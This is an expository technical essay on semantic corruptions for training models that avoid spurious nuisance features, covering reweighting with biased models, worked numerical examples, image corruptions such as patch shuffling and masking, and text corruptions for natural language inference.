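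This concerns the true probabilities, which a biased model only estimates. In finite samples, the estimates can come very close to 0 or 1 even when the true values do not, which makes weighting numerically unstable (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). A network that memorises its training labels causes a different problem. It gives nearly every example's own label a probability close to 1, so with balanced labels the weights are almost equal and the spurious correlation stays in the data. Puli and colleagues (2021) avoided this by cross-fitting, in which the model that sets an example's weight has not trained on that example. Proposition 1 assumes the biased model's probabilities are exact, so in practice the model's calibration also matters.

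### Two artificial cases where corruption is perfect

Puli and colleagues construct two small families in which ε is exactly zero. The first uses a permutation. The label y is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the nuisance z is a normally distributed number with mean Dy and variance 1. The value of D differs between members of the family. The input has three coordinates, all equal to z except the one in position y, which is −z:

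- y = 1 gives [−z, z, z]
- y = 2 gives [z, −z, z]
- y = 3 gives [z, z, −z]

The semantic feature is the position of the coordinate whose sign differs from the other two. No single coordinate reveals this position, because z can be negative. Finding it requires comparing the coordinates' signs. The nuisance is the sum of the three coordinates, which does not depend on their order.

Now let T shuffle the coordinates at random, which meets both requirements. If z is 1.5, the result is [−1.5, 1.5, 1.5], [1.5, −1.5, 1.5] or [1.5, 1.5, −1.5], each with probability one third, for every value of y. The shuffled input is therefore independent of the semantic feature given z. Its sum is still 1.5, which determines z, so the label is independent of z given T.

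The second family uses masking. Two fair coins a and b each come up 0 or 1, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The nuisance z is a positive number from an exponential distribution whose parameter depends on the label. The input is

x = [(2a − 1)z, (2b − 1)z],

which means that both coordinates have size z and each coin sets one sign. The label depends on whether the signs differ.

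T replaces the first coordinate with zero. The remaining sign reveals b, but a single coin is independent of the XOR of two fair coins. Because z depends only on the label and on noise of its own, b is independent of the label and the nuisance together. Given z, the masked input therefore contains no information about the label. Its size still equals z. (The paper prints a statement that T is independent of z at this point, an evident slip, since T determines z.)

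T is a semantic corruption if the semantic feature x* is whether the signs differ, but not if x* is the pair of signs, because one of the two remains visible. Masking half of the input works here because each half is useless without the other under the XOR rule, so it need not work under other rules.

In both families p_T equals p⊥ exactly, but a larger m would weaken the guarantee for an imperfect corruption. In the permutation family with D = 1, the average nuisance values for successive labels are only one standard deviation apart, yet m is about 200. Since an L1 distance never exceeds 2, the bound would be uninformative unless ε were below 0.01. In the XOR family with D = 1, m is infinite because one label becomes too rare at large values of z. The two distributions still match because the weights based on T and on z are the same, but Proposition 1 would give no guarantee for a slightly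 worse corruption.

### When shuffling is not enough

Puli and colleagues justify shuffling in general with a property of tasks with global semantics, where the meaning depends on how the parts of the input fit together. If e computes the semantic features from the original input, then e applied to the shuffled input contains no information about x*. This is weaker than their definition, which requires that no function can recover x* from the corrupted input once z is known.

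A corruption can make e useless while leaving enough information in the input to recover x*. Suppose the input is always (2, 1) when x* = A and (3, 4) when x* = B, and e computes x* by checking whether the first number is larger. After a random swap, the first number is larger half the time in either case, so e's output no longer depends on x*. But the sum is still 3 for A and 7 for B, so any model that adds the two numbers can recover x* perfectly.

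The same can happen with a shuffled bird photograph if a whole webbed foot fits into one square. The permutation family avoids this problem because its proof shows that the distribution of the whole shuffled input given z is the same for every label.

### Semantic leakage and nuisance loss in numbers

Real corruptions usually meet neither requirement exactly. To see what each failure does, suppose the input consists of only two features, the nuisance z and the semantic feature x*, which are independent given the label. There are two equally common labels, and in the training data z agrees with the label 90% of the time and x* agrees with it 80% of the time.

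If T returns z, the biased model assigns probability 0.9 to the label that matches z. Examples where z agrees with the label get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the others get 0.5/0.1, or 5. After weighting, z agrees with the label in 0.9 × 0.56, or 50%, of the data, which is no better than chance, while x* still agrees with the label in 80% of it.

Nuisance loss occurs if T returns z but flips it 20% of the time. The corrupted value then agrees with the label in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, and the weights are 0.5/0.74 = 0.676 and 0.5/0.26 = 1.923. Among the examples where z is right, 80% get the low weight and 20% the high one. Their weighted share is

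0.9 × (0.8 × 0.676 + 0.2 × 1.923) = 83.3%.

The nuisance z is wrong on 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.676 + 0.8 × 1.923) = 16.7% of the weighted data and right on the other 83.3%. Reweighting has removed less than seven of its 40 percentage points of accuracy above chance. It still predicts the label better than x*, so the best classifier for the weighted data follows z whenever the two disagree. In a setting where z agreed with the label only 10% of the time, this classifier would be 10% accurate, the same as without reweighting.

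Semantic leakage occurs if T returns z along with a copy of x* that is flipped 30% of the time. The copy agrees with the label in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. Weighting makes z and the copy jointly independent of the label, so z's agreement with the label falls to 50%, as intended, and the copy's does too. x* agrees with the label in 0.56/0.62 = 90.3% of cases where the copy agrees and 0.24/0.38 = 63.2% of cases where it disagrees. Weighting makes these two cases equally common, so the accuracy of x* in the weighted data is their average, 76.7%.

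This leak is fairly harmless. The best classifier for the weighted data still follows x*, and it would be 80% accurate in every member of the family, though its confidence would be lower than its accuracy. In an input with several semantic features, a leak could do more harm by making the main model rely more on features that did not leak than on better ones that did.

If T leaves both features intact, the biased model is the best possible classifier of the full input. Weighting by its probabilities then makes the label independent of everything in the input, so the main model has nothing to learn.

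The next table adds the quantities in Proposition 1, taking m at its smallest permitted value.

| What T returns | z agrees with y after weighting | x* agrees with y after weighting | ε | m | Bound mε | Actual L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 50% | 80% | 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| z, flipped 20% of the time | 83.3% | 80% | 0.32 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| z, and x* flipped 30% of the time | 50% | 76.7% | 0.05 | 7.8 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
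| z and x* | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 11.9 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The bound holds in every row, but it ranks corruptions poorly. A blank input has a lower bound than the noisy copy of z, although the noisy copy brings the data closer to the target. The value of ε alone also does not indicate how much the main model can learn. When the corruption removes nothing, ε is only 0.16, but the weighted data contain no signal.

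How quickly the results worsen depends on the kind of failure. In the middle column of the table below, T returns only a noisy copy of z, while in the right-hand column it returns an exact copy of z and a noisy copy of x*.

| How often T flips the noisy copy | Agreement of z after weighting (ideal: 50%) | Agreement of x* after weighting (ideal: 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
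| 10% | 74.4% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| 30% | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

If a corruption gets the background wrong in just one image in twenty, z keeps only 40% of its original advantage over chance. At an error rate of about 15%, z is again as good a predictor as x*. A faint trace of the semantic feature weakens the signal little by comparison, but a clear trace destroys most of it. These thresholds depend on the chosen percentages, but they suggest that a corruption should not lose much of the nuisance to remove the last traces of meaning.

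### Why ε cannot be measured without nuisance labels

Calculating ε requires p_tr(y | z), the predictions of a biased model trained on the nuisance itself, and values of z to average over the nuisance-randomised distribution. Anyone who had both could use the known nuisance directly and would not need a corruption.

No calculation from inputs and labels can avoid this. The families L and R from the proof of Theorem 1 have identical training data, in which the input is a pair of numbers and each number matches the label 90% of the time. Suppose T returns the right-hand number. In family L, that number is the nuisance, so T is a perfect corruption and ε is 0. In family R, it is the semantic feature, so T discards the whole nuisance and keeps all of the meaning, and ε is about 0.57.

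The biased model's accuracy does not show how much of x* a corruption removes. In the example with 90% and 80% agreement, the biased model is 90% accurate whether T returns z alone, z with a noisy copy of x*, or both features intact, because the most likely label always matches z. The probabilities differ, so a better fit to held-out labels would show that one corruption preserves more information than another, but not whether the extra information came from the background or from the bird.

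Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, report that methods that infer groups without nuisance labels have significantly lower worst-group accuracy than methods given the true groups. Their own method infers groups more precisely by using datasets in which the groups occur in different proportions, which is information that a single training distribution lacks. Puli and colleagues instead use knowledge of the semantic features to limit leakage. They cannot tell from that knowledge which nuisances a corruption has destroyed, so they rely on validation data to find corruptions that keep enough of them.

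## Choosing a corruption for images

An ideal corruption for Waterbirds would paint over the bird in every photograph with more of the same background. Cutting the bird out would not be enough, because a hole along its outline still shows its shape. Puli and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general method, since somebody may have to mark the object in every image. They propose four transformations that take less work, which rely on the semantic features differing from the nuisance in scale, position, frequency or brightness. They tried all four on Waterbirds and on chest X-rays. The X-ray task is to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the nuisance is the hospital that supplied the image. Both sets use images of 224 by 224 pixels.

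### Shuffling patches

Shuffling cuts the image into equal squares and puts them back in random order. The parameter is the side length of the squares. Puli and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 pixels, which give 1,024, 256, 64 and 16 squares. Shuffling suits tasks where the semantic feature, such as a wing, extends over many squares and the nuisance, such as water, is visible within one. Kuang and colleagues also use shuffling to hide the shape of objects from their biased model, because shape is basic to how people recognise things.

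The size of the squares is a compromise. A large square may contain a whole foot or beak, while small squares break up nuisances that are large objects, such as a dog beside a cow. At every size, shuffling removes nuisances that depend on position but preserves totals, such as the number of bright pixels. An enlarged heart covers more bright pixels than a normal one, so a model could still get some idea of the heart's size from a shuffled X-ray.

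### Masking a central region

Masking sets every pixel in a central square to zero. Puli and colleagues tried squares with sides of 112, 140, 168 and 196 pixels, which cover 25%, 39%, 56% and 77% of the image. Masking requires the semantic content to lie in the same known place in every image. Chest X-rays meet this condition well because the heart is always near the middle. Only a mask with sides longer than 154 pixels hides the heart completely, so the two smaller masks leave part of it visible. In a bird photograph, a long neck or tail may stick out beyond the mask.

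The mask also removes any nuisance it covers. This does little harm in Waterbirds, where water or forest usually surrounds the bird. It may do more harm in X-rays, because a large mask hides most of the lungs, whose whiteness helps to identify the scanner. The biased model then has to identify the hospital from the edges of the image.

### Removing low frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies that change slowly across the whole picture to high frequencies that change rapidly between neighbouring pixels. This corruption sets the lowest frequencies to zero and converts the result back into an image. Its parameter is the number of frequencies to remove. Puli and colleagues chose this corruption to target the heart, which appears on an X-ray as a bright area with little variation inside it and therefore consists mainly of low frequencies. In their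 example, removing the 56 lowest frequencies corrupts the heart.

This filter preserves ripples, leaves and scanner grain, but it removes nuisances that vary slowly across the image, such as the blue tint of a seascape or the overall brightness that one scanner gives its images. It works less well for birds than for hearts because the outline of a gull against the sky is a sharp edge. Sharp edges depend largely on high frequencies, so the biased model may still detect the outline.

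### Zeroing pixels by intensity

The fourth corruption sets every pixel brighter than a threshold to zero, again because the heart is bright on an X-ray. Puli and colleagues illustrate it with thresholds of 80%, 60% and 40%, and judge that the heart looks corrupted at 40%. Their experiments use thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4, and they don't explain how the two scales correspond. A high threshold probably fails because it leaves a black region in the shape of the heart, which disappears only when the surrounding tissue turns black too.

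This filter also erases bright nuisances, such as lungs that a scanner shows as white. In Waterbirds, there is little reason to expect birds and backgrounds to differ consistently in brightness. The filter's assumption holds for a white gull over dark water but not for a black cormorant against a bright sky. Puli and colleagues found that, of the four corruptions, only this one gave results that were sensitive to its parameter.

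### When colour or texture is the target

If the task is to sort digits by colour, converting the image to greyscale removes the semantic feature. Puli and colleagues did not test this, but research on which features image classifiers rely on suggests that the conversion removes colour with little effect on texture or shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on 800 photographs and found that two measures of texture and two of shape all stayed above 99% of their original values.

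Greyscale conversion has no strength to adjust, but it can preserve some colour information as brightness. Yellow becomes a lighter grey than blue, so a biased model can still tell them apart. Greyscale also removes any nuisance that consists of colour alone.

Blurring corrupts the semantic content of an image when that content is fine texture, as it may be when a model identifies types of land in satellite pictures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to blur an image. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, reduced their combined texture measure to 52% of its original value and their shape measure to 80%.

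They also found that greyscale conversion greatly reduced accuracy on most of their medical datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. This shows that the models relied on colour, but not that colour is semantic, because the colour of a tissue slide depends on how the laboratory stained it as well as on the disease.

The following table starts from the semantic feature, because that is what a user of this method must know.

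| What is semantic here | Example | Corruption | What to set | Nuisances it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arrangement of parts over a large area | Outline of a bird | Shuffle patches | Side of the squares, smaller than any telling part | Large objects, and anything that depends on position |
| The content of a known region | Heart in a chest X-ray | Mask the region | Size of the mask, large enough to cover the whole region | Everything inside the region |
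| Gradual variation | Heart as an even, bright area | Remove low frequencies | Number of frequencies removed | Overall tint and brightness |
| Bright areas | Heart beside darker lungs | Zero the bright pixels | Brightness threshold | Other bright areas |
| Colour | Colour of a digit's ink | Convert to greyscale | Nothing | Tints and coloured backgrounds |
| Fine texture | Type of land in a satellite picture | Blur | Strength of the blur | Scanner grain and other fine detail |
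| A small detail that can appear anywhere | A bird's beak | None of these is reliable | | |

Some tasks fit more than one row. The heart, for example, appears in three, and the best choice among them depends on which traces of the hospital remain after each corruption. Puli and colleagues mention combining corruptions as future work. Applying two in succession removes more of the semantic content, but it also removes every nuisance that either would remove alone.

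### Why cropping and noise are poor substitutes

Random cropping, one of Puli and colleagues' two baselines, keeps a random part of the image covering at least 8% of it. Many crops leave the whole bird intact. Others show mostly bird and little background, so they lose the nuisance and keep the semantic feature. Cropping improved only slightly on ERM in Waterbirds and did worse than ERM on the X-rays.

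Gaussian noise, the other baseline, adds an independent random number to every pixel, whether it belongs to the bird or the background. Yet on Waterbirds it closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and the known-nuisance version. Puli and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If the noise has standard deviation σ, each pixel is an unreliable measurement of the original colour, but the average of n pixels has a typical error of only σ/√n. The background fills most of the image, so a model can average over many more pixels of background than of any part of the bird.

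Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, the highest that Puli and colleagues tried. The standard deviation is then 2, too large for any single pixel to be readable. Averaging over 40,000 background pixels reduces the typical error to 2/200, or 0.01, so blue water is still easy to distinguish from green forest. Averaging over a beak of 100 pixels only reduces it to 2/10, or 0.2, which hides all but the strongest contrasts.

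Noise corrupts semantic content only incidentally, because what it hides depends on size rather than meaning. If a bird covered 10,000 pixels, its average colour would survive with an error of only 0.02. If the nuisance were a small hospital label in the corner of an X-ray, noise would hide the label before it hid the heart. On the X-rays, noise closed less than a quarter of the gap. Averaging over the large area of the heart could explain why noise helped less there, but Puli and colleagues did not test this explanation.

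### A nuisance that depends on position

An experiment by Puli and colleagues shows how a corruption that works on Waterbirds can be wrong for another task. Each 42-by-42-pixel image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its central 14 by 14 pixels and coloured patches everywhere else. The digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy. In the training data, each background patch has a 90% chance of taking a colour determined by the central image and otherwise takes a random one. In the validation and test data, all background colours are random.

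ERM scored 51.7% on the test set, close to chance, because it had learned to use the background. With a biased model trained on centrally masked images, the main model scored 71.1% for a 14-pixel mask and 70.3% for a 28-pixel mask. Both are near 75%, the most a model can score using the digit alone. The larger mask also hides part of the background, but this made little difference, probably because the remaining patches contain much the same information.

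Puli and colleagues consider patch shuffling unsuitable here because the colour that goes with a digit depends on position. If red on the left and green on the right indicated a 0, and the reverse indicated a 1, a shuffled image would contain red and green in either case, so the biased model could no longer detect the nuisance. Using 14-pixel squares would be even worse. The whole digit fits into one square, so shuffling would remove much of the nuisance and leave the semantic feature intact.

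### Do shuffled patches contain only nuisances?

Shuffling the squares of an image works as a semantic corruption only if each square reveals little about the object. The main evidence comes from vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into small patches, convert each into a list of numbers, and add a code for its position. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested such networks on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They shuffled the patches, rotated each one separately, or replaced the central patches with patches from the border.

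The researchers judged that people could rarely recognise the corrupted images, but the networks often could. A transformer with 84.1% accuracy on intact photographs still reached 57.8% after the researchers shuffled squares of 32 pixels. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

Qin and colleagues then trained a transformer only on shuffled images, with the original labels, and tested it on intact ones. It scored 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, about 5 points below the normally trained network. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, it scored 17 points below the normal network, a loss of nearly half that network's accuracy. Networks trained on altered images also relied more on texture. When shown pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, they chose the texture 5 to 31 percentage points more often than the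 normal network. Qin and colleagues conclude that the features that survive shuffling are useful but not robust.

#### Training a model to ignore shuffled images

If these features are harmful, a network should do better without them. Qin and colleagues therefore use the corrupted images as negative augmentation, meaning examples from which the network should *not* be able to recognise the class. They train one network instead of a biased model and a main model, and minimise

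L = L_clean + λ L_neg,

where L_clean is the ordinary loss on intact images and λ, between 0.5 and 1.5, sets the weight of the second term. They tried two main versions of L_neg. Let p(x) be the network's predicted probabilities for an image x, x̃ the corrupted copy, and K the number of classes. For each image, the losses are

uniform loss: −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x̃)

L2 loss: −‖p(x) − p(x̃)‖₂.

The uniform loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on the corrupted image. The L2 loss rewards any difference between the network's predictions on the original and corrupted images. It is lowest when the network confidently assigns the corrupted image to a different class, so it does not directly encourage uncertainty.

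The next table shows the results for shuffled patches. Rand-Augment and AugMix are ordinary augmentations that preserve the label. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that easily mislead classifiers, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with blur, noise and similar damage. The rows for the two losses show the change in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
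|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-Augment | 79.1% | 7.2% | 55.2% | 23.0% |
| with uniform loss | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| with L2 loss | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| AugMix | 78.8% | 7.7% | 57.8% | 24.9% |
| with uniform loss | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| with L2 loss | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Rand-Augment, larger pretraining set | 84.4% | 28.7% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| with uniform loss | +0.1 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
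| with L2 loss | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

Rotated patches gave similar gains, up to 1.7 points on ImageNet-C. The largest improvement, 2.4 points, came from shuffling patches, on a damaged version of CIFAR-100, a smaller set of photographs. Nearly all the changes on the robustness tests are positive. Processing twice as many images per step does not fully explain them, since doubling the batch size lowered accuracy. But the gains are small compared with the 17 points a network lost when it trained only on shuffled images.

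One possible reason is that a network can satisfy the new loss while still using the local features. After this training, accuracy on corrupted images fell almost to chance, while accuracy on intact images barely changed. The network may have learned to detect the artificial seams between squares and not classify images that contain them. But Qin and colleagues report some change on intact objects. For one network trained with rotated patches, the share of texture answers on the mixed pictures fell from 71.7% to 66.5%.

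#### The case for useful local features

Puli and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that nuisances are the only reason a model can predict labels from shuffled images, but the paper's experiments don't establish that. A cat's fur is visible in a small square of a shuffled image and helps to identify cats in photographs, but it may be missing from a cartoon. A network trained only on shuffled images has little else to use when the fur is missing. It would fail on cartoons even if every local feature were reliable in photographs, so its failure shows only that local features are not enough for cartoons. Whether fur is semantic depends on whether the task includes cartoons, which the person choosing the corruption has to decide.

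Burgert and colleagues tested people as well as networks. Twenty participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Shuffling the squares of a 6-by-6 grid reduced people's accuracy to 76% of its level on intact pictures. CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, also fell to 76%, while a conventionally trained ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, fell to 28%. Some participants may have guessed from the background, but people can clearly still get meaning from some shuffled photographs. These squares were much larger than those that worked best on Waterbirds, and would often have contained recognisable parts.

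Brendel and Bethge reported in 2019 that BagNets, networks that process only small patches of an image, classify ImageNet photographs surprisingly well. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests what such networks miss, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 squares. The squares show a wolf in one order, for example, and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so guessing scores below 2%.

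| Model | Score on the paired pictures | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Near chance | |
| Transformer trained on labels (ViT-B/16) | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| Transformer trained without labels (DINOv2-B/14) | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| Transformer trained on images and captions (SigLIP ViT-B/16) | 77.8% | 75.0% |

Two transformers with almost the same ImageNet accuracy thus differ by 54 points in how well they use the arrangement of parts. ImageNet does not require a network to learn arrangement, because real wolves and elephants also differ in their parts. Those parts are often semantic features, and shuffling leaves them intact if the squares are large enough to contain them.

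Researchers still disagree about whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded from ResNet50's steep drop in accuracy that these networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. Jiang and colleagues object that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much a network relies on a feature and how much information about the class the transformation destroyed. They also point out that shuffling mixes pieces of object and background and creates artificial edges. They replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion and compared distorted images with blurred images that were equally damaged, measuring damage by how well simple image statistics still separated the classes. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which suggests that they depend more on texture.

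If Jiang and colleagues are right, a convolutional biased model can learn a lot from shuffled squares, because shuffling preserves texture. In Waterbirds, that texture includes both the ripples on the water and the bird's plumage. Their measure of damage records only how well the classes separate, so it can't show whether the separation comes from the background or the bird.

Patch order also matters more to transformers than their high scores on shuffled images suggest. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) finds that position codes contribute substantially to how these networks represent space. In *SDCD*, Xia, Wang and Li (2026) asked models that answer questions about images whether particular objects were present. When an object was present, shuffling sharply reduced the models' confidence in the correct "yes". When it was absent, shuffling often increased their confidence in the wrong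 "yes", apparently because a texture such as cat-like fur on a pillow had more influence once the pillow's shape was gone. Their training-free method, a later relative of negative augmentation, subtracts a multiple of the shuffled image's scores from the original's, which penalises answers that don't depend on arrangement. They describe the shuffled image as preserving the objects' local meaning, so they use shuffling to remove structure rather than all semantic content.

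How well shuffling works therefore depends on the task and the size of the squares. It suits Waterbirds, where a model trained on evenly mixed backgrounds could predict the type of bird only slightly better than chance from 14-pixel squares. It would be a poor choice for telling apart two species that differ mainly in plumage, because the squares would still show the plumage and the biased model could learn from it.

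The type of biased model may matter too. Puli and colleagues used convolutional networks for their image experiments. Shuffling squares that line up with a transformer's patches leaves those patches intact. Qin and colleagues tested a transformer with 16-pixel patches on shuffled images. Its accuracy was 57.8% with 32-pixel squares, which line up with the patches, and 32.9% with 24-pixel squares, which don't. Part of that difference may come from the smaller squares, but a comparable convolutional network scored only 9.2%. Anyone using a transformer as the biased model should therefore choose squares that cut across its patches and check how much it can still recognise.

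## Choosing a corruption for text and paired inputs

Puli and colleagues tested their text corruptions on natural language inference, where each premise-hypothesis pair is labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Researchers built SNLI, a set of 570,000 such pairs, by showing crowdworkers a premise taken from a photo caption and asking them to write a hypothesis for each label (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*).

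The known nuisances come from the habits of people who write sentences on request. One is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, which tends to correlate with entailment. The others are word choices in the hypothesis, such as negation words, that correlate with particular labels regardless of the premise.

The semantic feature is the relation between the meanings of the two sentences. Puli and colleagues point out that it does not correspond to any simple subset of the words, so it is unclear how to annotate it. It cannot be cut out of a sentence the way a bird can be cut out of a photograph. Puli and colleagues instead use two corruptions, shuffling the words and hiding the premise.

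### Shuffling n-grams

The corruption cuts each sentence into runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams, and shuffles them. Puli and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 4. The premise "Jon speaks but Bob does not", for example, entails the hypothesis "Jon speaks".

| n | Pieces of the premise | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jon / speaks / but / Bob / does / not | 720 |
| 2 | Jon speaks / but Bob / does not | 6 |
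| 3 | Jon speaks but / Bob does not | 2 |
| 4 | Jon speaks but Bob / does not | 2 |

Shuffling single words can produce "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which contradicts the hypothesis, but the pair keeps its original label, "entailment". Likewise, a premise that began as "Bob speaks but Jon does not" can be shuffled into one that entails the hypothesis, while its pair keeps the label "contradiction". If the two premises are equally common in the data, the shuffled words carry no information about who speaks, and no model can do better than guess between the two labels.

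Shuffling larger pieces corrupts the text less. With n = 2, "Jon speaks" stays together in every order, so a model can match it to the hypothesis. With n = 3, the premise has only two possible orders, including the original, so a purely random shuffle leaves it intact half the time. Longer sentences rarely stay intact because they have more pieces to rearrange.

Splitting six words into pieces of n = 4 leaves a shorter piece, "does not". Puli and colleagues randomise the position of this leftover piece because it might otherwise always come last, leaving the end of the sentence unshuffled. They also shuffle before tokenisation, which splits some words into fragments for BERT, the language model they trained. Shuffling the fragments would scatter parts of a word across the sentence and could destroy the words that serve as nuisances.

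Shuffling each sentence separately keeps its words, so negation words and the word overlap between the two sentences survive, but it damages nuisances that depend on word order. For example, HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on overlap, includes hypotheses that repeat an unbroken run of words from the premise. Shuffling single words breaks up the run, but the hypothesis still shares all its words with the premise, so the biased model can detect much the same nuisance through overlap.

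Shuffling words also preserves their individual meanings. If the premise is "the man is asleep" and the hypothesis is "the man is awake", a model can recognise the contradiction from "asleep" and "awake" in any word order. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that this information remains. Kuang and colleagues also shuffle words to train biased models, for sentence pairs and online comments. Shuffled comments may retain more of the relevant meaning, since a single insult can decide whether a comment is toxic, wherever it appears.

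### Hiding the premise

Puli and colleagues illustrate premise masking with the premise "Alice sat while Bob stood", which entails "Alice sat" and contradicts "Bob sat". Without the premise, neither hypothesis gives a reason to prefer one label over another. If a model trained on hypotheses alone beats chance, it has presumably learned how crowdworkers write entailments and contradictions.

Premise masking removes more meaning than shuffling because it leaves no premise to reconstruct. But it also destroys the word overlap between the two sentences. A biased model that sees only "Alice sat" cannot detect whether "Alice" and "sat" occur in the premise, so it cannot help the main model avoid relying on overlap. Puli and colleagues therefore expected premise masking to help less than shuffling on HANS, and it did.

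### From hypothesis-only models to other paired inputs

Researchers first hid parts of inputs as a way to test datasets. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to do this. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy. High accuracy means that a model can partly solve the dataset in an unintended way. Premise masking trains the same kind of model but uses its predictions to guide the training of a main model instead of to judge the dataset.

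The procedure works for any input with separable parts. In visual question answering, a question-only model receives no picture, yet Feng and colleagues note that such a model can answer many of the questions. It may output "yellow" when asked the color of a banana because most bananas are yellow. In fact-checking, where a model predicts whether a passage supports a claim, a claim-only model receives no passage. For a multiple-choice test, one can hide the question and keep the options.

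Whether the remaining part contains only nuisances depends on the task. A model with some knowledge of geography can judge "Paris is the capital of France" without evidence. This knowledge is semantic if the task is to decide whether the claim is true, but it is a nuisance if the task is to decide whether a given passage supports the claim, because a passage about cooking does not support the claim even though the claim is true.

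Multiple-choice options are harder to classify. Given only the options "shark", "tuna", "cod" and "whale", a model might guess that the question asks for the mammal and choose "whale". This guess uses the meaning of the options, but it would be wrong if the question asked which animal people buy in tins.

Even in natural language inference, the hypothesis sometimes determines the label by itself. "Either it is raining or it is not" follows from every premise, so hiding the premise removes no information about the label. Such hypotheses are probably rare in SNLI, whose crowdworkers were writing about photographs. Premise masking assumes that the label depends on the premise, which is therefore reasonable for SNLI. But whether this holds depends on how people wrote the data, so it needs checking for each new dataset.

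### Cues that span both parts

A partial-input model can also miss nuisances. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. Together the two code words determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
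| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so the code word in one sentence gives no information about the label by itself. A model that sees both sentences can use the two code words to reach perfect accuracy without understanding either sentence.

In the XOR example, masking was a perfect corruption because the semantic feature depended on both halves of the input. Here the nuisance depends on both halves, so premise masking would destroy what the biased model should learn. Word shuffling would preserve both code words.

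Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the real SNLI data. Their BERT model was 88.28% accurate with both sentences and 70.10% accurate with the hypothesis alone. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%. With this extra word, the model correctly classified 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had misclassified.

In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the added noun is "camera", and the model correctly predicted a contradiction. The most similar training examples had captions about children smiling at a camera, so the model had probably learned that people near cameras do not cry. This association works for captions, but it cannot replace comparing the hypothesis with the full premise.

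Feng and colleagues count the whole improvement as an artefact because the added noun looks useless to people. That may be too strict. In another of their examples, the noun "train" helps the model conclude that a boy is playing with toys. The hidden part of the premise mentions a toy train, so the noun is some evidence, though weak, for the right answer.

Masking the premise removes cues such as "camera", which is a form of nuisance loss. The biased model never sees the noun, so its predictions cannot discourage the main model from relying on the combination of "camera" and "crying". Building a dataset to defeat partial-input models leaves a similar gap. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose creators selected answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, which saw the full input, solved it easily.

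### Full models can still use the premise

If a model can reach 70% accuracy without the premise, a model trained on the same data might never learn to use it. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. One copy received only the hypothesis and was 70% accurate on SNLI, while another received both sentences and was 91% accurate.

They then selected test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple model based on words and short phrases had classified correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicts it by placing the girl in a lush green field. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes to "entailment". A model that had learned only patterns in how people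 write hypotheses would give the same answer for both premises.

They edited 50 examples for each possible change of label and tested the full model on them without retraining it.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
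| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

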